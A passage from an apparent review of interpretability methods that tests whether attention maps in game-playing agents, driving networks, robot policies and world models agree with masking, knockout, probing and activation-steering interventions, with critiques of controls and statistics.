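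In some models, an attention head distinguished positions where too many brackets had closed from positions where the string was still in order. These models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the new strings, so attention patterns on familiar strings predicted behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that consistently favoured the faulty positions became worse at following the nesting rule, as expected. A more common kind of head favours faulty or sound positions depending on how the string ends. Models with this kind of head became better at following the rule, which means the attention pattern had been hindering them even though it was a reliable sign of the rule.

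The same intervention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Testing an agent by cutting part of its attention and checking the score could mislead in a similar way, because the agent may do without that part in ordinary play and still depend on it in rare situations.

Maps can also predict choices in a game. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) compared 50 agents trained on each of three versions of Pong. One had only the usual ball, one added a second ball that earned no points, and one added a second ball that did. The paper's maps come from relevance propagation rather than attention weights. This method traces a network's output back through its layers to the pixels.

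The researchers then set up 100 situations in which both balls reached the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. Agents whose maps gave one ball more relevance relative to the other tended to play that ball more often. Agents trained with the worthless ball still gave it some relevance and sometimes hit it, which their designers could not have learned from the score alone. These results are good evidence that the maps reflect differences between agents, but they don't establish why an agent went for one ball in a given situation.

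### Faithful on one task and not on another

*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) tested the attention map of a system that detects fake speech. The system computes acoustic measurements of a recording, such as irregularities in the voice, and turns them into six queries that attend to 13 layers of a large speech network. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step and checked whether removing the layers with the most weight caused the most errors.

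| Type of fake speech | Correlation between a layer's weight and the effect of removing it | Error rate with attention | Error rate without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | +0.62 | 2.00% | 2.76% |
| Synthetic speech | −0.28 (not significant) | 2.19% | 1.52% |

The weights are a fair guide to which layers matter for replayed recordings, but not for synthetic speech, where the system does better when the attention step's output is set to zero. With only 13 layers, both correlations are rough estimates, but the changes in error rate kept the same sign in all 2,000 resamplings of the test data.

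The design suggests how this can happen, because the classifier receives both the result of the attention step and a plain average of the same 13 layers, which bypasses attention. If the average already contains what the classifier needs, the attention weights can form a clear pattern that has no useful effect. Won observes that attention determines how information is mixed, and the classifier determines how much the mixture affects its output.

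The map was also extremely stable. When Won split the recordings into two halves, the maps from each half had a correlation of 0.999. A stable map is therefore not necessarily faithful. For game-playing agents, this means a successful test in Breakout doesn't show that a similar agent's map is faithful in Seaquest, or perhaps even that the same agent's map is faithful in a different phase of a game.

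### Learning what the weights are worth

Attention weights can become much more informative once researchers calibrate them against interventions. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) work with models that reason in text about an image. They divide the image into regions, use attention knockout to block each one, and measure its effect as the drop in the log-probability of the text the model originally wrote.

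Running this test for every region and every step of reasoning takes a lot of computation, so Kang and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict the results:

predicted effect = sum over heads of (learned weight of head × average attention from that head to the region)

They fitted the learned weights on 2,000 examples, with 32 random combinations of blocked regions for each. On one model, Qwen3-VL, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. Averaging the attention of all heads gave 0.40, and random scores gave 0.31. The last figure is surprising because random rankings should average zero, so these figures are best compared with one another. Averaged attention is only a little better than random scores, while the trained formula does about as well as the best gradient-based method in roughly a hundredth of the time.

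The attention weights thus contain a good deal of information about what matters, but some heads are more reliable than others, and the weights alone don't show which. The formula is also less accurate on kinds of material it wasn't trained on. When Kang and colleagues trained it only on mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.72 on mathematics and 0.54 on documents.

A similar calibration could help with game-playing agents. Researchers would measure the effects of masking on a sample of frames, then use them to fit a weight for each head's map. An agent with four heads, like that of Mott and colleagues, would need only four weights. The weighted maps would still miss the influence of the previous reward or the memory, since neither is a region that attention can mark.

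### What does agreement with people add?

Observers often judge an agent's map by whether it marks what they would look at. *Learning to Perceive in Deep Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) acknowledges that it relies on opinion in this way, and that a proper comparison would need an eye-tracker. In Space Invaders, its agent's glimpses seemed human because they stayed on the lower rows of enemies, which the player needs to destroy first. In another game, the glimpses did not seem human, because a person would presumably watch the paddle and the ball instead. Atrey and colleagues caution that observers may also read their own expectations into a map.

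*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares agents' saliency maps with human gaze in six Atari games. The researchers had eye-tracking data from expert players, but agents reach situations that experts never get into, so they trained a model to predict where people would look in any frame. They made the saliency maps by blurring parts of the screen, not by reading attention maps built into the agents.

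The average correlation between the agents' attention maps and predicted human gaze was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after it, so untrained networks scored more than half as high as trained ones. Even an untrained network responds to bright, sharp-edged objects, which are often the ones people look at. The trained agents' score is not as low as it seems, because the gaze model's own correlation with real gaze was only 0.56.

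Agents whose attention maps were more human-like generally played better. During training, the correlation between a map's similarity to human attention and the agent's score averaged 0.81, but anything that develops steadily with training would rise along with the score. A comparison of agents trained with different algorithms is more convincing. The correlation there averaged 0.63 across five games.

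Yet an agent can make a mistake even when its map looks human-like. Guo and colleagues collected 100 frames per game from just before the agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps in these frames were less human-like than usual, and in one example the agent ignored an enemy that people would have looked at. But in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps in these frames were more human-like than usual. In one frame, the agent's map covers Pac-Man and a nearby ghost, much as human gaze would, but the agent then runs into the ghost. Guo and colleagues conclude that this agent perceived the right things and made the wrong decision. They may be right, but the map doesn't show whether the agent had learned that the ghost was dangerous. Lorenz and colleagues similarly report that their agent picked out the player's character as relevant but did not play effectively.

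Human gaze also doesn't show all the information people use. Guo and colleagues found that agents trained to give weight to very distant rewards attended to the number of lives left in Breakout, which people rarely look at. But people can remember how many lives are left, and can notice things at the edge of vision without looking at them. A gaze map misses information used in these ways, just as an agent's attention map misses information held in its memory.

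Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to recover this missing part from the players' actions. One network masks most of a frame's features, and another predicts the player's next action from what remains. Masks learned from human play agreed with predicted gaze better (3.26, where chance is 1) than masks learned from agents' play (2.49). The masks also kept things that people seldom look at. In the racing game Enduro, players watch the road ahead, but the mask also kept their own car.

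These masks are not guaranteed to be faithful. Krauss and Yairi argue that keeping the two networks separate ensures the masks show what matters to the decision. But the networks train together, and Jethani and colleagues have shown that a separate selector trained this way can encode the answer in its choice of features.

Krauss and Yairi got a clearer result from a second experiment, in which they trained new agents on only about 16 per cent of the features in each frame. Agents given the features selected by masks learned from human actions did slightly better on average than agents given all the features. Those given the features selected by predicted gaze learned poorly in all six games. Evidently the places where people look don't contain enough information for these agents, at least, to learn the games well. An agent whose attention map differs from human gaze may therefore be using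 information that people use too.

An agent can also play well when its map doesn't look sensible. Mao and colleagues tested Catformer, an earlier agent that combines a transformer with other kinds of network. It averaged 19.98 points in Pong, where the maximum is 21, and 1,427 in Space Invaders, close to the 1,455 of a standard convolutional network. They described its maps as "disorganized" and cautioned that maps don't necessarily improve with performance.

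These maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to estimate which image features matter to an output. The published examples cover two frames from each game. Catformer might have used parts of the screen that mean nothing to a human observer, or Grad-CAM's estimate might have been wrong. To find out, one would have to change those parts of the screen and see whether the agent plays differently.

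Guo and colleagues recommend using human gaze to decide where to run such experiments. Frames where an agent's map differs sharply from human gaze are good places to look for a mistake. In the Montezuma's Revenge example, one could move the neglected enemy and check whether the agent changes course. The Ms. Pac-Man frame is worth testing the same way even though its map looks right, because only moving the ghost would show whether the agent takes it into account.

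## Does removing what an agent attends to change what it does?

Masking the regions an agent attends to often leaves its behaviour unchanged. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) masked the bright regions of a driving network's attention maps one at a time and checked whether its steering changed. Masking had no effect for 62 per cent of the regions on one set of recorded drives and 58 per cent on another.

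### Masking a driving network's bright regions

The network learned by imitation, from videos of people driving. It receives the view through the windscreen at 80 by 160 pixels and predicts how sharply the driver turned. Convolutional layers turn each frame into a grid of 10 by 20 locations, which the network weights in the same way as Sorokin and colleagues' Atari agent. The driving network then passes on all 200 weighted locations side by side instead of adding them up, which keeps the layout of the scene and made its predictions more accurate. On one dataset, its average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, about the same as for two networks without attention (2.54 and 2.58).

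Kim and Canny first divide the attention map into regions, because the map itself doesn't mark where one bright region ends and the next begins. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, smooth it, and scatter 500 points over it at random, with more points where the weight is higher. The points also have a position in time, so a region can persist over several frames. The clustering method DBSCAN then groups points that lie close together and discards isolated ones. Kim and Canny draw the smallest convex outline around each group, or "blob". Finally, they set every pixel inside the outline to zero, run the network again and measure how much worse its prediction becomes. If masking a blob makes no difference, they remove it from the map.

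Kim and Canny's introduction instead describes the last step as setting the blob's attention weights to zero, which could give different results. Blacking out pixels adds a dark shape to the image, and the network then computes a new attention map, which may be bright somewhere else. *Discrete-WAM* (2026) reports such a shift in a driving model whose attention maps are bright over the sky. When the upper part of the image was missing, the model attended more to things like lanes and vehicles. Given only the upper part, it could still plan a plausible but less accurate path.

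According to Kim and Canny, attention covers some regions that turn out not to matter because the attention step has to find everything that might be relevant and pass it to the rest of the network, which determines what matters. For example, their network attends to trees and bushes in places where road signs commonly stand. They compare this process to a person noticing something at the edge of vision and then looking straight at it to identify it.

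If this explanation is right, the attention map is correct to show a bush as bright, because the network has to check that spot to find out that there is no sign. Masking the bush with a black patch leaves the steering unchanged because the patch contains no sign either. The same attention weight might well have mattered if a sign had been there. The filtered map therefore shows what affected one prediction, but leaves out places where a different object might have changed it.

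The two percentages are less certain than they look. They depend on how large a change counts as an effect, and Kim and Canny give no cut-off. Kim and Canny also trained some versions of the network with a penalty that spreads attention over more of the image, which may have produced some of the blobs that had no effect. And masking one blob at a time can't reveal redundant cues, such as lane markings on either side of the car that are each enough to steer by. Masking all the blobs that had no effect individually would show whether the network can do without them.

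### A bottleneck for clearer driving maps

In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) tried to remove the surplus regions by changing the network instead of filtering its maps. They started from ChauffeurNet, a driving network that takes a top-down drawing of the scene, with lanes, traffic lights, other road users and the intended route, and predicts the car's next ten positions. When they added ordinary soft attention, the maps vaguely covered everything that might be relevant, and the predictions became less accurate.

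Kim and Bansal's model sums the weighted features of the whole scene, together with position codes, into a single vector, much as the agent of Mott and colleagues does. Because the vector can hold little information, training favours attention maps that give weight only to what the prediction needs. But the layout of the road is hard to compress. Forcing it through the bottleneck made either the maps denser or the predictions worse, so they added a second branch that passes the road information directly, without attention. The resulting model was slightly more accurate than the original ChauffeurNet, and its maps highlighted things like a stop sign, a crossing or the car ahead.

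To measure how concentrated a map is, they use its entropy, where α is a location's weight:

entropy = −(sum over locations of α × log α)

On the 50 by 50 grid, an attention map that weights every location equally has an entropy of log 2,500, or about 7.8. A map that divides its weight equally among four locations has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.4, and is much easier to read. But its entropy doesn't depend on where those four locations are or whether they affect the driving.

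Because the network also gets the road layout from the extra branch, a dark stretch of road on the attention map may still influence the car's path, and a bright stretch might have no effect through the attention step.

Kim and Bansal also changed the drawing to see how the map would respond. When they deleted the other vehicles from one scene, attention moved from the cars ahead to a stop sign. In another, changing the traffic lights from red to green moved attention from the lights to the cars ahead. They conclude that the model focuses on the correct cues. The examples show that the map changes with the scene, but they don't include a comparison of the predicted paths, so they can't show that the bright objects determined where the car would go.

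In other examples, the map did not highlight something a driver should check, such as the oncoming lanes at an intersection. Kim and Bansal acknowledge that either the model overlooked those lanes or the map failed to show that the model had used them. One could test which is true by adding an oncoming car to the drawing and checking whether the predicted path changes.

### Two checks on the Atari agent

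Mott and colleagues tested their agent's maps from the other end, by removing the dim regions instead of the bright ones, with the cut-off at a tenth of the map's highest weight. They played each game 15 times with the change and 15 times without it:

| Game | Score as a share of the normal score |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

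None of these scores differs clearly from 100 per cent, although a real loss of a fifth on Breakout would also fit the data. The result suggests that the agent doesn't need the low-weight parts of its attention maps. It doesn't show that the agent needs every high-weight region, because the test never removes one. If one head always attended to an irrelevant decoration, the scores would be the same.

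How much weight the test removes also depends on how a head distributes it across the map. If a head spreads its weight evenly over all 540 locations, none of it falls below the cut-off and the test removes nothing, but if it puts half on one location and spreads the rest evenly, the test removes all the weight outside that location. Mott and colleagues found both concentrated and diffuse heads but don't report how much weight the test removed from each.

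Their second check, the comparison with blur-based saliency maps, does affect bright regions. They made one saliency map for the policy and another for the value estimate. In their published example, from Ms. Pac-Man, blurring changed the policy most near Pac-Man, where one head was bright, and the value estimate most along the corridors further ahead, where another head was bright.

This is evidence that what is in the bright regions affects the output. However, the comparison network without attention was also most sensitive to the area around Pac-Man, and any competent player of this game might be, so that part of the agreement is weaker evidence. The value estimates are more informative because the comparison network's estimate depended mainly on the score display, while the attention agent's depended on the corridors, consistent with its map. Mott and colleagues judged the match by eye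 and did not measure how closely the two kinds of map agree across many frames.

### Cutting attention in robot policies

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied attention knockout to two vision-language-action policies for robots, π0.5 and OpenVLA. Like Geva and colleagues, they blocked attention links by setting the links' scores to minus infinity before the softmax. Some cuts stop image and text tokens from exchanging information while the model processes its inputs. Others stop the action tokens from reading the images or the text. The table gives π0.5's success rates when a cut applies to every layer, on four sets of simulated tasks with 200 trials each.

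| Links blocked in π0.5 | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Action to images | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Action to all text | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Action to the instruction only | 86.0% | 97.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Action to the start marker and line break only | 57.5% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Images to text and text to images | 0.0% | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% |
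| Images to text, text to images, and action to all text | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |

π0.5 depends on attention from its action tokens to the images, but on three of the four task sets it depends little on their attention to the text. In OpenVLA, by contrast, blocking access to the text while the model produced actions reduced success to zero on every set, while blocking access to the images reduced average success from 70.5 to 23.4 per cent. A map of attention from actions to images therefore covers less of what OpenVLA needs at that stage than of what π0.5 needs.

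LIBERO-10 consists of longer tasks, most of them in two parts. π0.5's drop to 39 per cent on them came largely from blocking two formatting tokens, a start marker and a line break, which carry no meaning of their own. Blocking these alone reduced performance by 36 percentage points, while blocking only the instruction reduced it by 7.5. Perhaps the model uses the two tokens to store general information, as some vision transformers use patches of background. Without the separate cuts, the drop could easily have been taken as evidence that π0.5 has to attend to its instruction again to complete these tasks.

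Shi and colleagues also looked for the layers where these links matter most. Blocking a single layer may not reveal much, because residual connections can carry information around it, so they also blocked three, five or seven neighbouring layers at a time. On LIBERO-10, blocking the action tokens' attention to the images in and around one vulnerable layer was enough to bring π0.5 down to 4 per cent.

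Similar tests can check whether a model uses the reasons it writes down. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) examines two driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. In one test scene where the car drives through a green light, hiding the written reasoning from the planning step barely changed either model's path.

### The same cut in a changed scene

A pathway that seems unnecessary in familiar scenes may have a large effect in unfamiliar ones. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) blocked π0.5's action tokens from attending directly to the instruction. When every object was in its usual place, the robot still reached for the correct object in 199 of 200 trials, much as Shi and colleagues would have predicted.

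The researchers then swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. The unmodified policy reached the right object in only 29 of 200 trials and usually went to the place where that object had stood in training. Blocking the policy's direct link to the instruction raised the number of successes to 64. When the researchers instead stopped the image tokens from reading the instruction, the policy never reached the right object. The instruction evidently guided the arm to the object through the image tokens but pulled it back to the old place through the direct link.

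The attention maps did not show this conflict. In tests with nine objects, attention from the object's name to its new location was 6.4 times the average for the image, yet the arm mostly went elsewhere. Blocking the direct link more than doubled the number of correct reaches, but the action tokens' attention to the moved object barely changed, at 1.04 times its earlier value in the median trial.

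Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that each cut blocked only the intended route. For example, once the image tokens could no longer attend to the instruction, shuffling the instruction's words had no effect on them.

### Is the damage real or a reaction to strange conditions?

None of these networks trained on pictures with black shapes cut out of them, or with some of their attention links missing. If a network fails under such conditions, it may have lost something it needs, or it may be reacting badly to unfamiliar conditions. This objection applies mainly to tests that find damage. It hardly affects Kim and Canny's dismissal of some blobs, because the steering stayed the same even though the picture was strange. For results like theirs, the more serious worry is that the network had a backup for what was removed.

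Editing a network's hidden states raises the same problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common methods often create states the network would not produce by itself. Suppose the natural states of one kind fill a circle of radius r. If an experimenter combines the horizontal coordinate of a state at the right edge with the vertical coordinate of a state at the top, the result lies r√2 from the centre, outside the circle.

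An unnatural state can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's output doesn't change. But an unnatural state can also activate normally inactive pathways, and these may happen to produce the behaviour the experimenter expected. A result that confirms a hypothesis may therefore still be an artifact of the unnatural state.

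One failure in the π0.5 results probably came at least partly from the unusual conditions the knockout created. Blocking the exchange between images and text reduced success on LIBERO-10 to zero, but also blocking the action tokens from reading the text raised it to 71.5 per cent. The second block can't give the robot more information, so lost information can't fully explain the zero. Perhaps text tokens that had never mixed with the images disrupted the action tokens, and the second block prevented this. Shi and colleagues warn against equating failures under knockout with the failures a policy would have in natural conditions.

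Something similar may have happened when Itaya and colleagues inverted their agent's mask. The agent then averaged 194 points in Ms. Pac-Man, below the 248 that random play averages. The gap is small, but an agent that had only lost information should do about as well as random play.

One reply to the objection is to try several replacements for the missing part. Shi and colleagues covered the object that π0.5 had to handle with background colour, plain black or a coarse mosaic, and average success fell by 76, 46 and 29 percentage points respectively. The replacements differed even more when they covered the gripper on the Object tasks. Background colour reduced success from 95.6 to 3.2 per cent, but with black it was 97.4 per cent. Blacking out the gripper leaves its position visible, which suggests that the policy needs the position but not the detailed appearance. The result also shows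 that covering the gripper with an unnatural patch isn't harmful in itself. Qiu and colleagues also use more than one replacement, masking tokens inside a world action model with both zeros and averages.

Researchers can also compare a cut with control cuts of the same kind. In Shi and colleagues' tests, stopping π0.5's action tokens from attending to the instruction lowered performance by 1.3 points on average, while blocking the images lowered it by 95.9, so blocking links is not always destructive. But an instruction has far fewer tokens than the images, so the two cuts differ in size as well as content. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses more closely matched controls in GPT-2, a small language model, comparing five selected attention heads with 1,000 random draws of other heads, including draws from the same layers. Switching off the selected heads had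 a clearly larger effect on new data, but the effect was not reliably specific to the task they seemed to support.

Controls are just as important when researchers add something instead of removing it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) gave π0.5 an empty instruction and inserted visual activations recorded during normal runs. The robot then succeeded in 70 to 80 per cent of trials on each of three task sets, compared with 22, 6 and 62 per cent in the control runs. On the third set, the inserted activations therefore explain much less of the robot's success than the success rate alone would suggest.

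Random variation can also hide a real effect. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026), strengthening a model's attention to selected road users moved its planned path by 0.107 metres on average. The model starts each plan from random noise, and changing that noise moved the path by 3.23 metres, about 30 times as much. The effect of attention became visible only in comparisons between runs that started from the same noise.

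The best evidence against the objection comes from cuts that improve behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct link to the instruction, π0.5 reached the moved object more often and completed the task in 81 of 200 trials instead of 15. Strange conditions are unlikely to make a robot so much better at a specific task, though they might easily make it clumsy.

Researchers can also train a new network without the part in question, so that its absence is no longer a change from training. Mott and colleagues trained agents whose queries don't come from memory, and Robine and colleagues left out the reward tokens. These experiments show whether a network can learn the task without that part, but not whether the original network was using it, because the new one may have learned a different strategy.

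Grant and colleagues avoid this drawback by training the edit instead of the network, with a penalty that keeps edited states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made the edited states more natural, and the edits predicted the model's behaviour as accurately as before. For images, the closest equivalent is to change the state of the game, as Atrey and colleagues do, so that the game renders a frame that could occur in play.

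## Do interventions inside world models agree with their attention maps?

Researchers can also mask and edit parts of world models by replacing single image tokens or shifting hidden states, then observe how the predicted frames or the robot's movements change. If attention maps are a good guide, intervening where attention weight is highest should cause the largest changes. Few studies have tested this directly, and the results of those that come closest depend a good deal on how the researchers intervened.

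### Reading the ball's position from IRIS

Zhang tested IRIS, whose transformer predicts an Atari game from 16 image tokens per frame, on Breakout and Pong. Zhang began by finding out what the transformer's hidden states contain, using 10,000 frames from each game and the true positions of the ball and paddle from the console's memory. For each fact, Zhang trained a probe, a small model that tries to predict the fact from a network's internal numbers. The main probes are linear, which means they multiply each number by a fixed weight and add up the results. Their score is

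R² = 1 − (probe's squared error / squared error of always guessing the average)

so a perfect probe scores 1 and a useless one scores 0 or less.

| Fact about Breakout | Probe on IRIS | Probe on raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | 0.85 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical position | 0.58 | −0.48 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In Pong, the probes reached 0.97 for the ball. We learn little about IRIS from the results for the paddle and the score, because a probe on raw pixels does equally well. The ball is more informative, but for its horizontal position in Breakout, a probe on the autoencoder that makes the tokens already reached 0.83 and a probe on the transformer reached only 0.85, so the transformer's attention heads hardly make the ball easier to find. Zhang suggests that the transformer deals with movement over time instead, which a probe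 on single frames can't measure.

A probe shows that information is present in a network but not whether the network uses it, so Zhang also masked tokens, shifted hidden states and examined the attention weights.

### Attention and masking in IRIS

The transformer has 40 attention heads, four in each of its ten layers. For each head, Zhang averaged the attention weight on each of the 16 image positions to make a 4-by-4 map. The heads' entropy, the measure of spread that Kim and Bansal used for driving maps, ranged from 1.0 to 1.75, compared with 2.83 for an even spread. This range is roughly equivalent to dividing the weight equally among three to six tokens. The four most selective heads put the most weight on different parts of the screen, and Zhang takes this to suggest that they divide the tracking of the game's objects among them.

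An average map is poor evidence that a head tracks an object, though. A head that followed the ball would attend to different positions at different times, so its average would be spread out, whereas a head that always attended to the top left corner would have a very selective average, whatever was there.

To mask a token, Zhang replaced it with zeros, an average value, or a random entry from IRIS's list of 512 image codes. Zhang measured the effect as the KL divergence between the transformer's predicted probabilities before and after masking, which is zero when they are identical and larger the more they differ. The order of positions by effect was nearly the same for all three replacements, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between zeros and averages and above 0.99 between zeros and random codes. In Breakout, masking the top-left token, which covers part of the score and bricks, had the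 largest effect and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

Zhang concludes that tokens containing objects matter disproportionately. Because the replacements agree, the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of one unusual replacement, but this token may rank highest for other reasons. The area around the score looks much the same from one frame to the next, so the transformer may predict it mainly by copying, and it could copy a false token as readily as a true one. The token also comes first in each frame's sequence. The robot policy π0.5 depended heavily on a start marker with no content of its own, so IRIS might depend on the first token partly because of its position.

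Zhang also compared each token's masking effect with its distance from the ball. The correlation was about 0.56 in Breakout, where distance accounts for roughly 31 per cent of the variation, and about 0.13 in Pong, where it accounts for roughly 2 per cent. Zhang suggests that information depends less on location in simpler scenes such as Pong.

The positive correlations with distance are puzzling because they imply that masking a token matters more the farther it is from the ball. A transformer that concentrates on the ball should show the opposite. The positive sign would fit the large effect of the top left token, since the ball is often far from that corner. If Zhang measured closeness instead of distance, the correlations would support a moderate focus on the ball in Breakout and hardly any in Pong.

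Zhang never compared the attention weights with the masking effects token by token, although both exist for the same 16 positions. Such a comparison should cover many frames, because with only 16 positions a single rank correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to stand out from chance. It would also need a way to combine the 40 heads. In models that reason about images, Kang and colleagues predicted masking effects much better with fitted head weights than with a plain average of all heads.

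Even a perfect match between interventions and attention maps would explain only the transformer's predictions, because IRIS's policy doesn't read the transformer when it acts. Zhang's edits also change tokens and hidden states, not the game itself. Swapping the ball's token for a random one might produce a frame with no ball or with two, and neither would show how the transformer would predict a real game in which the ball was somewhere else.

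### Why shifts need a random direction for comparison

A linear probe assigns a weight to each number in the hidden state, and together these weights define a direction in which, according to the probe, the ball moves to the right, for example. Zhang shifted the hidden states in one of the transformer's middle layers along such directions:

new state = old state + α × probe direction

The size of the shift, α, correlated with the change in the predictions at 0.97, whether the direction represented the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position or the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses this information.

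But nearly any direction would give a correlation this high. The KL divergence is zero when there is no shift, and for small shifts it grows with the square of α in any direction that affects the output. Suppose a researcher tries shifts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 in an arbitrary direction and measures KL divergences of 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 units. The correlation between the two lists is 0.96. If every divergence were a thousand times smaller, the correlation would still be 0.96.

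The size of the change is more informative than the correlation. At a shift of 40, the change was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model relies more on the paddle. To interpret these numbers, we would need to know how much change a shift of 40 in a random direction produces. If that were also about 0.002, the ball's direction would matter no more than a random one. Zhang's controls (raw pixels, an untrained network and shuffled labels) test only the probes, not the shifts.

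The KL divergence also doesn't show what changed. It could be the same whether the predicted ball moved to the right, as intended, or disappeared. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a test of whether an intervention changes the prediction as intended, using birth years stored in a language model. The test replaces the part of one prompt's hidden state that lies along the probe's direction with the corresponding part from another prompt, then checks whether the predicted decade moves towards the second prompt's decade. The paper's main finding is that probes trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) tend to use directions that fail such tests. Zhang's probes have a penalty, so this objection applies less to them.

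Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, show how much a random control can change the conclusion. Their world model predicts the motion of two discs that can collide, using a hidden state of 192 numbers. They edit this state once to give a disc a different velocity, then let the model predict the next 12 steps without further help. An edit succeeds if the predicted path is close to the one a simulator computes for the new velocity.

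Liu and Chen fixed the procedure in advance and tested it on three newly trained models. Velocity edits met all the criteria in two of the three, while random shifts of the same size met them in none, so the procedure does more than disturb the hidden state. Predictions after edits to a disc's position passed the basic test in all three models used for development, but so did predictions after a random shift or no edit at all. Passing that test therefore does not show that the position edits worked.

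A large effect from a shift in a chosen direction is much more informative when random shifts have very small effects. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) reports that in a driving model called Alpamayo, a shift along a direction associated with the car's action moved the planned path by 0.142 metres, about 54 times as far as shifts in random directions did.

A comparison with random interventions needs an outcome measured independently of the probe. *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) studied a small version of DreamerV3, a world model with a recurrent memory. A probe found a direction in its hidden state that reflects how often the model's recent predictions had gone wrong, which Aadithiyan calls confusion. Removing this direction lowered the probe's confusion score by 0.586, more than removing any of 50 random directions did. However, the probe's score is calculated from that direction,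 so removing it was almost certain to change the score. The effect also carried over to the model's later states, which is better evidence that the model keeps this information. But the error of the model's next prediction, which is measured without the probe, didn't clearly change in any of five training runs.

### Two maps for one robot

Qiu and colleagues made an attention map and a masking map for a world action model that controls a humanoid robot. Here, the attention map covers at least part of the route from the image to the action. They made it by averaging the attention weights over all heads and action tokens. For the masking map, they masked one token at a time and measured how much the predicted action changed.

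In Qiu and colleagues' attention example, the robot had to handle a banana with its right hand. The predicted video was plausible, but the attention map was bright over the resting left hand and the table. In their masking example, the brightest spot was a person in the background when they replaced tokens with average values, and the whole background was bright when they used zeros. They conclude that irrelevant parts of the scene strongly affect the robot's actions.

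Each of these heat maps shows a single scene, and Qiu and colleagues rescaled the masking maps so that the smallest effect became 0 and the largest became 1. If masking moved the arm by 1.0 millimetre at the least sensitive location and 1.1 at the most sensitive, the first would appear completely dark and the second completely bright.

They also measured the effect over a set of samples. In each one, they marked by hand the area where the robot's hand meets the object, masked the tokens there, and then masked a set of background tokens. The ratio is

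R = change in action from masking the hand-object area / change in action from masking background

and a value of 1 means that both have the same effect. The table gives the ratios for the original model and for the version they later retrained.

| Change to the tokens | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with average values | 8.41 | 10.31 |
| Replace with zeros | 1.95 | 2.82 |
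| Shuffle | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Swap with tokens from outside the area | 8.36 | 10.19 |

Even before retraining, the area around the hand and object had 8.41 times the effect of the background. This is hard to reconcile with the heat map in which a person in the background mattered most. The ratio covers many samples, so it is better evidence of how the model usually behaves. The heat map may show an unusual scene, or masking single tokens may have a different effect from masking a whole group.

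Yet the ratio drops to 1.95 with zeros and to 0.99 with shuffling. The drop probably comes more from the replacements than from the robot. A patch of plain table is likely to have hidden states close to the average, so replacing them with the average changes little, while those of a hand holding a banana are much more distinctive. If each token were a single number, 10 for the hand and 3 for the background, with an overall average of 2, replacing both with the average would change them by 8 and 1, a ratio of 8. Replacing them with zeros would change them by 10 and 3, a ratio of 3.3. If the arm moved in direct proportion to these changes, it would be equally sensitive to both tokens, but the measured ratio would be 8 or 3.3 instead of 1.

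Zeros may also be unlike anything the decoder received in training. If they disturb the decoder wherever they appear, they increase both the ratio's numerator and denominator and bring the ratio closer to 1. The background would then look more important than it is.

Swapping gives almost the same ratio as averaging, probably for a similar reason. Most of the image is background, so swapping usually replaces a background token with another piece of background, but it replaces the hand with something quite different.

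The ratio for shuffling doesn't show that the background matters as much as the hand. If shuffling only rearranges the tokens within an area, all their contents remain available, and their order doesn't affect attention's weighted sum unless the decoder adds its own position codes. Both changes may therefore have been tiny, and two equally tiny changes also give a ratio of 1. The sizes of the changes would settle this, but Qiu and colleagues report only the ratios.

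Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalWAM*, explain why a world action model might use the background. To predict the video, the model needs a description of the whole scene, including the tablecloth and any clutter. They prove that, under certain conditions, matching human demonstrations guarantees only that each movement depends on at least as many hidden variables as it should, so it may also depend on extra ones. To address this, they add a route to the action decoder that favours a small number of tokens. In most of the frames they show, this route's weight falls on the object and its destination. However, their default robot policy also keeps the original route, so information from areas with little weight can still reach the action.

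### What changed after retraining

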